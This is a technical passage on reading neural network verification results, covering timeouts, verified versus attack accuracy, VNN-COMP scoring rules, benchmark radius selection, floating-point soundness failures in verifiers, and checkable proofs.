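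A run that stops at its time limit can still provide enough information to prove or refute a property. Suppose a solver maximising $x_7$ in the small network runs out of time at the root of its search, with an upper bound of 3 and an input that gives $x_7 = 2$. The bound proves that $x_7$ never exceeds 3.5, and the input refutes the claim that it never exceeds 1.5. Whether $x_7$ is always at most 2.5 is still open. The solver's status is "time limit" for all three questions, so a user should check the proven bound and the best input before counting the run as undecided.

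Identical entries in a results file can also mean different things. The 2021 competition log, printed by Bak and colleagues, lists both ERAN and a tool called DNNF as "timeout" for ACAS Xu property 2 on network 4-2. DNNF only searches for counterexamples, and other tools proved that this property holds, so DNNF could never have settled it, but ERAN might have with more time.

A timeout is also poor evidence that a network is fragile. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) looked for features of an instance that predict running times and timeouts. It discarded simple measures of size, such as the number of layers, mostly because they predicted too little. The smallest margin among sampled inputs matched failures better than the average margin did, because a single region where the property nearly fails can make the whole instance hard to verify, even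 when the network is robust.

### Two meanings of "infeasible"

In a solver's output, "infeasible" means that no point satisfies the constraints, which proves the property. In ordinary prose, the word often means that a method requires too much computation to run, as when Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022) write in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* that naive case analysis "quickly becomes computationally infeasible for large networks".

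"Infeasible" can mean two different things. "The mixed-integer program was infeasible" means the solver proved that the program's constraints have no solution, while "mixed-integer programming was infeasible on this network" means the method produced no answer. If a paper's wording is unclear, the running time may help, because a solver that proved infeasibility must have finished before its time limit.

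To interpret an infeasible result, the reader needs to know which constraints the solver found infeasible. During branch and bound, infeasibility in one case settles only that case. A mistake in the input constraints can also make a program infeasible. If a typing error requires one pixel to be both below 0.4 and above 0.6, no input qualifies, and any property of any network will appear to be proved. A simple safeguard is to remove the constraint on the output and solve again. The program should then be feasible, since any image in the box satisfies it.

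### Verified accuracy and attack accuracy

Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. Attack accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and an attack fails to break. The true share of robust images lies between the two, because every proved image is robust and every broken image has a counterexample.

ETH Zurich reports both for the MNIST network it lists as "ConvSmall [NOR]", where NOR means ordinary training. The radius is 0.12, and ERAN used PRIMA's joint constraints with at most 30 binary neurons in the final program.

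| First 1,000 test images | Number |
|---|---|
| Classified correctly | 980 |
| Not broken by the attack | 746 |
| Proved robust | 598 |
| Undecided | 148 |

The attack found counterexamples for 234 images, and another 148 have neither a counterexample nor a proof. The network is therefore robust on between 59.8% and 74.6% of these images.

Let $V$ be the number of proved images, $A$ the number that survive the attack and $R$ the unknown number that are truly robust. Then

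$$A - V = (R - V) + (A - R).$$

The first term on the right is the number of robust images that the verifier failed to prove robust, and the second is the number of images with a counterexample that the attack missed. For ConvSmall, the two terms add up to 148, but the reported figures are not enough to calculate either one.

Either term can be large on other networks. On the MNIST network 6x100, β-CROWN proved 189 more images robust than PRIMA did, so PRIMA's proofs were too weak for at least 189 of the images it left undecided. Tjeng and colleagues computed exact answers for one network and found that a PGD attack had missed counterexamples for almost 10% of the test images. A wide gap is therefore a reason to try both a stronger verifier and a stronger attack.

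The percentage also depends on the denominator. The 598 proofs are 59.8% of all the images, 61.0% of the correctly classified ones and 80.2% of those that survived the attack. Papers use all three, sometimes under similar names.

Two networks can be ranked by robustness only if their ranges for the number of robust images do not overlap. In ETH Zurich's results for two PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 2/255, ConvSmall is robust on between 446 and 482 of 1,000 images and ConvBig on between 483 and 613, so ConvBig is more robust on these images by at least one image. The MNIST networks 6x200 and 9x200, tested at the same radius as each other, have overlapping ranges of 690 to 901 and 624 to 911. PRIMA proves more images robust for 6x200, but 9x200 could still be more robust.

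### What mean times hide

Calculating a mean running time requires assigning a time to runs that never finished. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) counted each timeout as one hour, the time limit. The paper compared verifiers on the OVAL set, which has 100 properties for each of three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks. Each entry below gives the mean time in seconds and the share of timeouts.

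| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaDNB | 309 (7%) | 166 (4%) | 11 (0%) |
| Proximal BaBSR | 809 (20%) | 499 (10%) | 207 (3%) |
| ERAN | 806 (5%) | 632 (9%) | 546 (0%) |
| BaBSR with linear programs | 1,352 (25%) | 1,237 (17%) | 783 (7%) |
| Mixed-integer program | 2,582 (57%) | 1,703 (38%) | 1,831 (25%) |

De Palma and colleagues developed BaDNB, a branch-and-bound verifier. Proximal BaBSR uses similar fast bounds but an older rule for choosing splits. Both ran mainly on a graphics processor. The researchers took ERAN's results from the 2020 competition, where ERAN ran on a 14-core CPU.

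On Base, ERAN and Proximal BaBSR have almost the same mean time, but only because each timeout is counted as one hour. Proximal BaBSR is faster when it finishes, averaging about 111 seconds on 80 properties, but ERAN finishes more properties, averaging about 659 seconds on 95. If each timeout were counted as two hours, the means would be 1,529 seconds for Proximal BaBSR and 986 for ERAN.

Which verifier is best on Base also depends on the measure. BaDNB has by far the lowest mean, but ERAN has two fewer timeouts. ERAN would have the lower mean only if each timeout counted as nearly eight hours. On Deep, both verifiers settled every property, so their means, 546 seconds for ERAN and 11 for BaDNB, include no timeouts. BaDNB's lead there doesn't depend on how timeouts are counted, though it still depends on the hardware.

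In a second test in the same work, on two larger networks, BaDNB had an hour per property and ERAN had five minutes, because ERAN's results again came from the competition. De Palma and colleagues state this difference, but they count every timeout as an hour for both tools. On the first network, this gives ERAN a mean of 1,137 seconds and BaDNB a mean of 211. If ERAN's 23 timeouts counted as five minutes each, its mean would also be 211 seconds. That comparison would be unfair to BaDNB, whose mean under a five-minute limit would be at most about 50 seconds. BaDNB is faster, but the published ratio of 5.4 does not measure by how much.

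Leaving unfinished runs out of the average makes a tool that solves only easy instances look fast. Wu and colleagues report the total time on solved instances. On one of their MNIST networks, a basic search using linear programs solved 24 instances in an average of 21 seconds each, and an improved version solved 36 in an average of 121 seconds each. The higher average may come from the additional, harder instances, so it does not show that the improved version is slower on the same instances.

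### The Sum-of-Infeasibilities comparison

The improvement that Wu and colleagues tested is a way of searching for counterexamples inside a relaxation. In the triangle relaxation, a ReLU with input $x$ may have an output $y$ that is too large. They define its error as

$$E = \min(y,\; y - x) = y - \max(0, x),$$

and add up the errors of all the ReLUs. This total is the "sum of infeasibilities". It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every ReLU has its correct output. A relaxed solution with a total of zero is therefore a real counterexample.

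Suppose the solver looks for a violation of the property that $x_7$ never exceeds 1.5 on the small network, so it requires $x_7 \geq 1.5$. At the input $(1, 0)$, the correct outputs are $x_5 = x_6 = 1$, which satisfy the constraint with no error. If the constraint is $x_7 \geq 2.5$ instead, the total error must be at least 0.5, because the correct outputs never add up to more than 2. Since the minimum error is above zero, no counterexample exists.

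A linear-programming solver cannot minimise this total directly, because the minimum of two expressions is not linear. So the procedure, DeepSoI, chooses one of the two expressions for each ReLU and minimises the resulting linear sum. It then switches the choice for one random ReLU and solves again. It always keeps a switch that lowers the sum, and sometimes keeps one that raises it, to avoid getting stuck. After two rejected switches, it stops, and branch and bound splits on a ReLU.

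Wu and colleagues built DeepSoI into Marabou and compared it with two configurations of ERAN on 990 instances from 11 networks. Each run had one processor thread, 8 GB of memory and one hour of processor time.

| Verifier | Solved, of 990 | Total time on solved instances |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou with DeepSoI | 730 | 90,822 s |
| ERAN, DeepPoly bounds and Gurobi | 663 | 148,075 s |
| ERAN, joint constraints and Gurobi | 645 | 213,343 s |

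The DeepSoI paper leaves out α,β-CROWN, OVAL and another leading verifier, mainly because they run on graphics processors. Its stated aim was to show that its implementation was reasonable, not that it was better than every other solver. The results therefore support claims about verifiers running on one processor thread, but don't show where DeepSoI would rank among all the tools available in 2022.

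DeepSoI's lead of 67 instances over the better ERAN configuration also varies by network. It includes 31 instances from one network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway and 20 from the deepest CIFAR-10 network, while ERAN solved more instances on three of the 11 networks. In another test, with two threads per tool, DeepSoI's advantage came mostly from finding more counterexamples. Both tools could quickly prove most of the properties that held, so they differ less on proofs than the totals suggest.

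Tighter bounds can take longer to compute, which can reduce the number of instances solved within a fixed time limit. ERAN's joint constraints give tighter bounds than DeepPoly, but the configuration that used them solved 18 fewer instances. On one traffic-sign network, both configurations solved all 90 instances, but the one with joint constraints took 16 times as long.

### How the time limit changes the ranking

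Researchers often plot the number of solved instances against the time allowed, which shows the ranking at every limit up to the longest one tested. In the study by Wu and colleagues, ERAN with DeepPoly bounds solved more instances than every other configuration at short limits, but all three versions of DeepSoI overtook it at about 30 seconds. Wu and colleagues suggest that splitting immediately is better on easy instances, where DeepSoI's extra search is wasted.

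*PEREGRiNN* (2020) found an even sharper change on 300 robustness instances, with one processor core per verifier. Neurify proved many more instances than any other verifier at very short time limits, but it never proved more than 150. PEREGRiNN and Venus were slower on the easy instances. Stopping the experiment early would have put Neurify first, even though its lead did not carry over to the harder half of the instances.

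Faster hardware, like a longer time limit, can increase the number of proofs without any change to the method. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) reports that moving its verifier to a graphics processor sped up verification by 82.8% on the ACAS Xu benchmark and 89.8% on a benchmark of sentence classifiers, so it could verify more instances before the limit.

### How VNN-COMP turns outcomes into a score

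VNN-COMP runs each tool itself and converts the outcomes into points. Ladner and colleagues describe rules for 2026 that differ considerably from those of 2021:

| Outcome | Points in 2021 | Points in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | 10 | 10 |
| Counterexample that simple attacks miss | 10 | 10 |
| Counterexample that simple attacks find | 1 | 10 |
| Wrong answer | −100 | −150 |
| Timeout, error or "unknown" | 0 | 0 |
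| Fastest correct answer | +2 | no bonus |
| Second-fastest correct answer | +1 | no bonus |

In both years, the organisers divided each tool's points on a benchmark by the highest total any tool achieved on it and multiplied by 100. A tool's overall score was the sum of these scores over all benchmarks.

The 2021 speed bonus separated tools that gave the same answers. On ACAS Xu, four tools tied on both proofs and counterexamples, but nnenum was more often the fastest. It earned 1,910 points to α,β-CROWN's 1,732, which gave them benchmark scores of 100 and 90.7. In the eran category, VeriNet finished 118 points ahead of ERAN. It got 20 of those points by settling two more images and the other 98 through speed.

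Because speed earned points, the organisers also corrected for start-up time. Loading software and reserving a graphics processor could take several seconds, longer than some of the proofs. They ran each tool on trivial networks, took its shortest time as the start-up time and subtracted that from all its running times. They counted any remaining time below one second as one second and treated times within 0.2 seconds of each other as equal.

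This procedure put ERAN at a disadvantage. ERAN took 3.7 seconds to start on the CPU, which it used for two benchmarks, and 7.1 seconds on the GPU, which it used for the rest. Subtracting the shorter time from every result left about 3.4 seconds of start-up time in each GPU result, enough to lose ERAN the bonus on easy instances. ERAN scored 581.1 under this method, just behind OVAL's 582.0.

When the organisers subtracted the start-up time for the hardware each run actually used, ERAN's score rose to 643.4 and OVAL's became 581.8. This moved ERAN from fourth place to third, although it had solved no additional instances. The ranking also depended on how the organisers judged conflicting answers.

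The 2026 rules avoid this problem by using start-up times only to adjust the time limits. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its limits, and that choice matters more now that an answer after one second earns as many points as one just before the limit.

Every benchmark has the same weight, so an additional proof counts for more on some benchmarks than on others. In 2021, it added about 6 points out of 100 on oval21, where the best tool had 164 raw points, but only about half a point on ACAS Xu. Tools also score nothing on benchmarks they do not enter. nnenum, which entered only four of the nine, won ACAS Xu but came eighth overall. The overall ranking therefore measures how many kinds of network a tool supports as well as how well it verifies them.

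### Fixed radii and radii chosen for each image

The eran category used one fixed radius per network. With a fixed radius and randomly chosen images, the share of images proved estimates a lower bound on the network's robustness at that radius. But many images may be so easy that every tool proves them, or so hard that none does, and these images don't help compare tools.

The OVAL team avoided this in oval21 by choosing a separate radius for each of its 30 images:

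1. A binary search finds the largest radius at which a standard attack fails.
2. A second search finds the smallest radius at which bounds from a triangle relaxation fail to prove robustness.
3. The benchmark uses a radius two-thirds of the way from the smaller of these values to the larger.

For example, if the relaxation begins to fail at 0.010 and the attack fails up to 0.022, the radius is 0.018. Neither the relaxation nor the attack succeeds at that radius, so a verifier needs a stronger method to settle the case.

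The oval21 instances are much harder than those in eran, because the benchmark's designers chose the radii to be difficult. α,β-CROWN settled 61 of the 72 instances in eran but only 14 of the 30 in oval21, while ERAN settled 47 in eran and 8 in oval21. Given how the radii were chosen, the lower oval21 results don't show that its networks are less robust. The proved share is also not a verified accuracy, because each image has a different radius.

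Choosing difficult instances can also favor some methods over others. De Palma and colleagues explain that the older OVAL set used radii that made the problems neither easy nor intractable for the verifier BaBSR. The set would therefore exclude an instance that BaBSR solves at once, even if it is hard for another method. In the 2021 benchmark of residual networks, the designers removed every image for which a PGD attack found a counterexample. No tool found a counterexample for the remaining images, so the benchmark barely tests a tool's ability to find one.

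### Whether one verifier dominates

Competition teams see most of the benchmarks in advance and can tune their tools for them. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) notes that α,β-CROWN's competition script adjusts ten parameters for each benchmark. A user with a new network does not have settings tuned for it.

König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, tested complete verifiers from such a user's point of view. They ran the tools largely as published on 38 CIFAR-10 and 41 MNIST networks, using about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time. No verifier was best on all instances, even when they compared CPU tools and GPU tools separately.

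Their analysis also measures what each tool adds to the others. A tool's marginal contribution is the number of instances that only it solves. Suppose verifiers A and B solve the same ten instances and C solves two different ones. A and B each have a marginal contribution of zero, while C's is two. The Shapley value averages the number of instances a tool adds over every order in which the tools could be added, which gives 5 for A, 5 for B and 2 for C. A ranking by solved instances would put C last, although it is the only tool whose instances no other tool solves.

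König and colleagues analysed CPU and GPU tools separately as well as together because it is difficult to compare them fairly. A GPU verifier usually needs the whole device for one query, while a CPU verifier can run one query on each core. If a CPU tool takes 160 seconds per query but runs 16 at once, it completes as many queries per hour as a GPU tool that takes 10 seconds per query. A table of times per query would make the GPU tool look 16 times faster. GPUs are also typically more expensive to run.

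The study covers only image classifiers and local robustness, and it predates the newest tools. In 2026, α,β-CROWN decided 94% of the competition's regular instances, so other verifiers can add fewer answers there. But its developers could prepare for those benchmarks, so the result does not show how far it would lead on networks that nobody had tuned it for. For such networks, König and colleagues recommend considering a portfolio, which either runs several verifiers in parallel and stops at the first answer, or predicts from an instance's features which verifier to run.

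## When a verdict is wrong

A portfolio that stops at the first answer returns a wrong verdict whenever that answer is wrong. DeepPoly and the mixed-integer encoding never prove a false property in exact arithmetic. In practice, rounding errors, solvers that accept slightly violated constraints, and bugs can each lead a verifier to report a proof for a property that the network violates.

### Rounding and the order of additions

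A floating-point number has a fixed number of binary digits, so a computer replaces the exact result of each operation with a nearby number that it can represent. *TAO* (2025) gives the standard model of this error. For addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, the computed result is

$$\mathrm{fl}(x \circ y) = (x \circ y)(1 + \delta), \qquad |\delta| \le \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $1.1 \times 10^{-16}$ in 64-bit arithmetic.

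Rounding error grows with the size of the result, so a small number can vanish when a computer adds it to a large one. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives two examples. The sum $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, which cannot represent $2^{24} + 1$, and to 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The order of the terms can also change the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, working from left to right, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ comes to 0, but $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ comes to 1.

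A small rounding error can produce a false proof. Suppose the smallest margin in the box is $-10^{-8}$, so the property fails, but rounding puts the verifier's lower bound $3 \times 10^{-8}$ above that margin. The bound is then positive, so the verifier reports a proof. Directed rounding prevents this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the exact value always stays between them.

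### What ERAN guarantees

ETH Zurich states that ERAN is sound under floating-point arithmetic, except for the linear and mixed-integer solver that RefineZono and RefinePoly use. According to Szász and colleagues, the DeepPoly and DeepZ implementations account for rounding by storing an interval for each coefficient instead of a single number and adding further error terms. When ERAN passes a problem to Gurobi, the verdict also depends on Gurobi's arithmetic. This includes the "complete" option, which solves a mixed-integer program.

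Most verifiers guarantee less than ERAN. Of the 12 tools that Bak and colleagues describe for the 2021 competition, only ERAN is listed as floating-point sound, and even its guarantee excludes the solver. Szász and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN ignores rounding errors in its bounds and that MN-BaB only adds a small constant in certain places.

### How a solver's tolerance loosens a constraint

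A mixed-integer solver accepts a point if every constraint holds to within a small tolerance and every binary variable is close enough to 0 or 1. The effect of these tolerances depends on $l$ and $u$, which multiply the binary terms in the constraints $y \le u\,a$ and $y \le x - l\,(1-a)$.

Suppose the solver has a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ for binary variables and the verifier has only the loose bounds $l = -10^6$ and $u = 10^6$. The solver accepts $a = 10^{-6}$ as 0, but the first constraint then allows $y$ to reach $10^6 \times 10^{-6} = 1$, so a neuron with $x = -1$ could output 1 instead of 0. With $u = 2$, the same tolerance would allow $y$ to reach only 0.000002.

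On the small network, these loose bounds would produce a false counterexample. At the input $(1, 0)$, both $x_3$ and $x_4$ equal 1. If the solver sets both binary variables to $1 - 10^{-6}$, the second constraint allows $x_5$ and $x_6$ to reach 2 each. The solver would then report $x_7 = 4$ as a violation of $x_7 \le 2.5$. Running the network on $(1, 0)$ gives $x_7 = 2$, which exposes the mistake.

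This kind of tolerance admits extra points, so on its own it leads to false counterexamples. Rounding in the solver can cause the opposite error, a false proof. Near $10^{12}$, neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00012 apart. If a constraint contains terms of that size that should cancel, the computed sum may be off by more than the tolerance, and the solver may reject a point that satisfies the constraint. If that point was the only counterexample, the solver reports "infeasible" and the verifier reports a proof. Tight bounds make both errors less likely.

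### False proofs from a complete verifier

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such errors systematically. They tested MIPVerify, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, with Gurobi as its solver. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, and ran both with five PyTorch implementations of convolution. All five compute the same function in exact arithmetic but round differently.

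The search had three steps:

1. **Find an image that is barely robust.** They darkened a test image until MIPVerify could still prove robustness but would fail after a further change in brightness of less than $10^{-7}$.
2. **Find the worst input in its box.** MIPVerify itself supplied an input at which the margin was almost zero.
3. **Let rounding do the rest.** They made tiny random changes to that input, staying inside the box, until the running network misclassified it.

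They started from 32 images per dataset, which gives 320 combinations of image and implementation. In 82 of these, or 26%, they found a misclassified input inside a box that MIPVerify had certified.

| Convolution implementation | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
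| GPU, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm is faster than the others but less accurate, and it accounts for 32 of the 82 cases.

Jia and Rinard adjusted each image to be as close as possible to the point where the proof fails, so the 26% is not an error rate for ordinary test images. The figure matters most when an adversary can choose the inputs. Many searches failed because the solver timed out before finding an input close enough to the point where the proof fails, so a faster solver might have led to more false proofs.

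CROWN resisted this attack because its bounds are loose. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. However, when Jia and Rinard could also choose the weights, they built a network that CROWN certified but that misclassified under all five implementations. In exact arithmetic, one of its neurons always outputs 0, but rounding makes the output slightly positive when the network runs. The final layer was sensitive enough for this to change the class.

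### The ideal network and the deployed one

Szász and colleagues distinguish the ideal network, the exact function defined by the weights, from the deployed network, a program running on particular hardware. A verifier that is sound for the ideal network can still be wrong about the deployed one, even if it computes the proof in exact arithmetic, because the proof is only about the ideal network.

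To show how far the two can differ, they modified an MNIST network that complete verifiers prove robust on 97 of the first 100 test images at a radius of 0.1. They added neurons that sum very large and very small numbers, so that the sum depends on the precision or the order of the additions. One possible sum leaves the network's answers unchanged, while the other changes nearly all of them and lowers accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%.

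Two of the five test networks respond to numerical precision, and three respond to the order of operations. One of the precision networks misbehaves in 32-bit arithmetic and the other in 64-bit. The network Order1 misbehaved in five of the eight tested combinations of software, hardware and batch size. In PyTorch on a GPU, its accuracy was 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at once.

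The next table shows how many of 100 images each verifier reported as robust. Szász and colleagues expect a verifier to cover every possible deployment, so they count only 0 as correct.

| Verifier | Precision | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 96 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| DeepZ | 94 | 0 | 0 | 94 |
| RefinePoly | 97 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| RefineZono | 97 | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| MIPVerify | 97 | 0 | 97 | 97 |
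| MN-BaB | 97 | 0 | 97 | 97 |
| β-CROWN | 97 | 0 | 97 | 97 |
| GCP-CROWN (β-CROWN with cutting planes) | 97 | 0 | 97 | 97 |

DeepPoly and DeepZ reported the same numbers on the precision test and on Order3 as on the unmodified network, so they missed the change. Szász and colleagues attribute the correct results on Order2 to chance details of the verifier, such as wider intervals or a different order of additions. On Order1, MIPVerify and MN-BaB were correct only because their computations happened to trigger the misbehavior.

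The standard is strict, given that none of the eight deployments triggered Order3 and DeepPoly's 96% on the precision test would be right for a network that runs in 64-bit arithmetic. The modified networks also contain enormous weights, which Szász and colleagues admit are easy to spot. Their results matter mainly to someone who verifies a network from an untrusted source. The results don't show how often rounding changes the answers of an ordinary network.

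### Why one order or precision does not cover another

Directed rounding protects only against errors in the verifier's own calculation. Suppose a verifier adds $1 + 1 + 2^{53}$ from left to right in 64-bit arithmetic. Every step is exact, so the interval contains a single number, $2^{53} + 2$. A deployed network that starts with $2^{53}$ rounds $2^{53} + 1$ back to $2^{53}$, does the same after adding the second 1, and ends with $2^{53}$, which lies outside the interval.

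A verdict can also be wrong when the verifier and the network use different floating-point precision. A 64-bit verifier computes $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24} = 1$ without rounding, so its interval can exclude the 0 that a 32-bit network would produce.

ERAN's additional error terms widen the intervals but do not remove the problem. If DeepZ adds nine 1s and then $2^{53}$, its lower bound is still above $2^{53}$. Adding the same numbers in the opposite order gives exactly $2^{53}$ in floating-point arithmetic, so the interval misses that result. Szász and colleagues prove that the interval computed with interval arithmetic always contains the exact sum, and that it contains the floating-point sum if the numbers are added in the order used in deployment.

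### Remedies and their cost

One simple precaution is to leave a safety margin, for example by verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, because a network can magnify a rounding error by any factor. They discuss three stronger remedies:

- **Exact solvers.** A mixed-integer solver that works with fractions makes no rounding errors, but it would probably be too slow. The verifier would also have to compute $l$ and $u$ exactly. The proof would hold only for a network that runs in exact arithmetic, which no deep-learning library they knew of provided.
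- **Conservative solvers.** Rounding every bound in the safe direction takes less computation. The proof then depends on how the network runs, and switching to the Winograd algorithm or to 16-bit numbers can invalidate it.
- **Quantised networks.** If all activations are multiples of $s_0$ and all weights are multiples of $s_1$, then every exact sum of their products is a multiple of $s_0 s_1$. As long as the rounding error is less than half that step, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value. The drawback is that the user has to train a different kind of network, and in 2020 researchers knew much less about how to make such networks robust.

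For ordinary networks, even ERAN's slow, rounding-safe arithmetic does not cover every deployment.

Szász and colleagues describe conditions under which a remedy could work, but they do not offer a finished one. The deployed network must always perform its operations in the same order, and the verifier must follow that order with the same precision and rounding. A user who changes the hardware or the batch size may then need a new proof. If the order is unknown, the verifier has to find the orders that give the smallest and largest sums, a problem the researchers suspect is NP-hard.

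Another approach is to verify the network's program code, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on 912 such tasks. Without models of the mathematical library, ESBMC solved 162 correctly and gave no wrong answers, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC solved 371 and gave wrong answers on 121. Researchers are also working on rounding in the mixed-integer approach, as in *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*, which is cited in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

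### Contradictory answers in the competition

In the 2021 competition, some tools reported that a property held while others reported a violation. Bak and colleagues list 26 such conflicts for Marabou, 14 for Debona, 12 for NNV, five for NV.jl, one for Venus and none for ERAN.

The organisers did not know the correct answers, and the rules did not require tools to supply counterexamples. The organisers considered accepting the majority's answer, but the published results use a rule called odd-one-out, which counts an answer as wrong only if one tool gave it and all the others disagreed. They ignored the instance if only two tools answered and they disagreed, or if several tools gave each answer. Bak and colleagues acknowledge that the outvoted tool may have been right.

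Judging by the published scores, all 26 of Marabou's conflicts were on verivital, a benchmark of 60 instances with pooling layers. α,β-CROWN proved 53 of these and reported violations on the other seven. Marabou received credit for 27 proofs and seven violations, so its other 26 answers must have been reported violations of properties that α,β-CROWN proved, and these look like false counterexamples.

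NNV appears to have made the more dangerous mistake. It was credited with 53 proofs and no violations on verivital, and seven of its answers conflicted with those of other tools, so it must have reported proofs on the seven instances where five other tools reported violations.

Comparing answers cannot expose a false proof if no other tool decides the instance. On oval21, NNV received credit for 16 proofs, four more than any other tool, although two of its other answers conflicted with those of other tools. Nobody could tell whether the extra proofs were valid. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case from 2023. Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, and no participant found a counterexample. The results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

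Later competitions require a tool that reports a violation to supply a counterexample, which the organisers run through the network. Before 2026, they accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this enlarged the input region, so one tool could prove the property on the original region while another found a "counterexample" just outside it, and both would count as correct.

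In 2026, the input had to satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers ran it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the output missed its constraints by at most $10^{-4}$, the tool still received full points, but the organisers could not use that answer to penalise a rival's proof. Fixing the version makes borderline verdicts reproducible, although ONNX Runtime also rounds. A false proof that no other tool refutes still earns full points.

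### Planted counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues address this gap by building instances with a known counterexample. For each one, they choose a random input in the box and train the network to misclassify it by a small margin. At the same time, they use adversarial training to make the network classify the rest of the box correctly, which hides the counterexample from attacks. They then discard any instance on which a stronger attack succeeds or the network classifies the planted input correctly.

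SoundnessBench contains 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. If a verifier claims to have proved a property that one of these counterexamples disproves, it has a bug. The benchmark revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three of the best-known verifiers.

SoundnessBench also includes ordinary instances without planted counterexamples, so that developers cannot assume every property is false. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every instance in the version that entered the 2025 competition has a counterexample, so that version lacks this safeguard. The organisers included SoundnessBench again in 2026. A verifier can pass the test and still be unsound, because a bug may affect only other kinds of networks or properties.

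### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can provide evidence for each verdict. For a violation, the counterexample is enough. For a verdict that the property holds, *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a proof as a copy of the verifier's search tree, with a list of multipliers at each leaf. Multiplying each leaf's constraints by its multipliers and adding the results must give a contradiction.

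For the property that $x_7$ never exceeds 2.5 on the small network, the earlier search tree has three leaves. A counterexample would need $x_7 \ge 2.5$. At the leaf where the ReLU on $x_3$ is inactive, $x_7 = x_6$, and the upper line for $x_6$ is $x_6 \le \tfrac12 x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 + 1$. The proof multiplies each of the input constraints $x_1 \le 1$ and $-x_2 \le 1$ by $\tfrac12$. Adding them to the upper line gives

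$$x_7 \le \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + 1 = 2,$$

which contradicts $x_7 \ge 2.5$. The other two leaves also give a limit of 2. The checker also has to confirm that the leaves cover every case and that the bounds behind the upper line are valid. It can do all this in exact fractions without knowing how the verifier found the proof.

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that checking proofs shifts the need for trust from a large program written for speed to a much simpler one. Marabou can produce such proofs for several piecewise-linear activation functions and has its own checker. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a checker written in a language in which its developers could also prove it correct, and calls it the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

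Producing proofs takes extra computation, which researchers are trying to reduce. The method in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) first verifies the property on a smaller, simplified network, using any verifier. It produces proofs only if this succeeds, one for the small network and one showing that the small network covers everything the original can do.

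Zhou and colleagues note that methods for producing proofs are tied to particular verifiers, so they cannot be used to check the many tools that return only a verdict. Even a checked proof applies only to the network as computed in exact arithmetic, unless its constraints also describe the deployed network's rounding.
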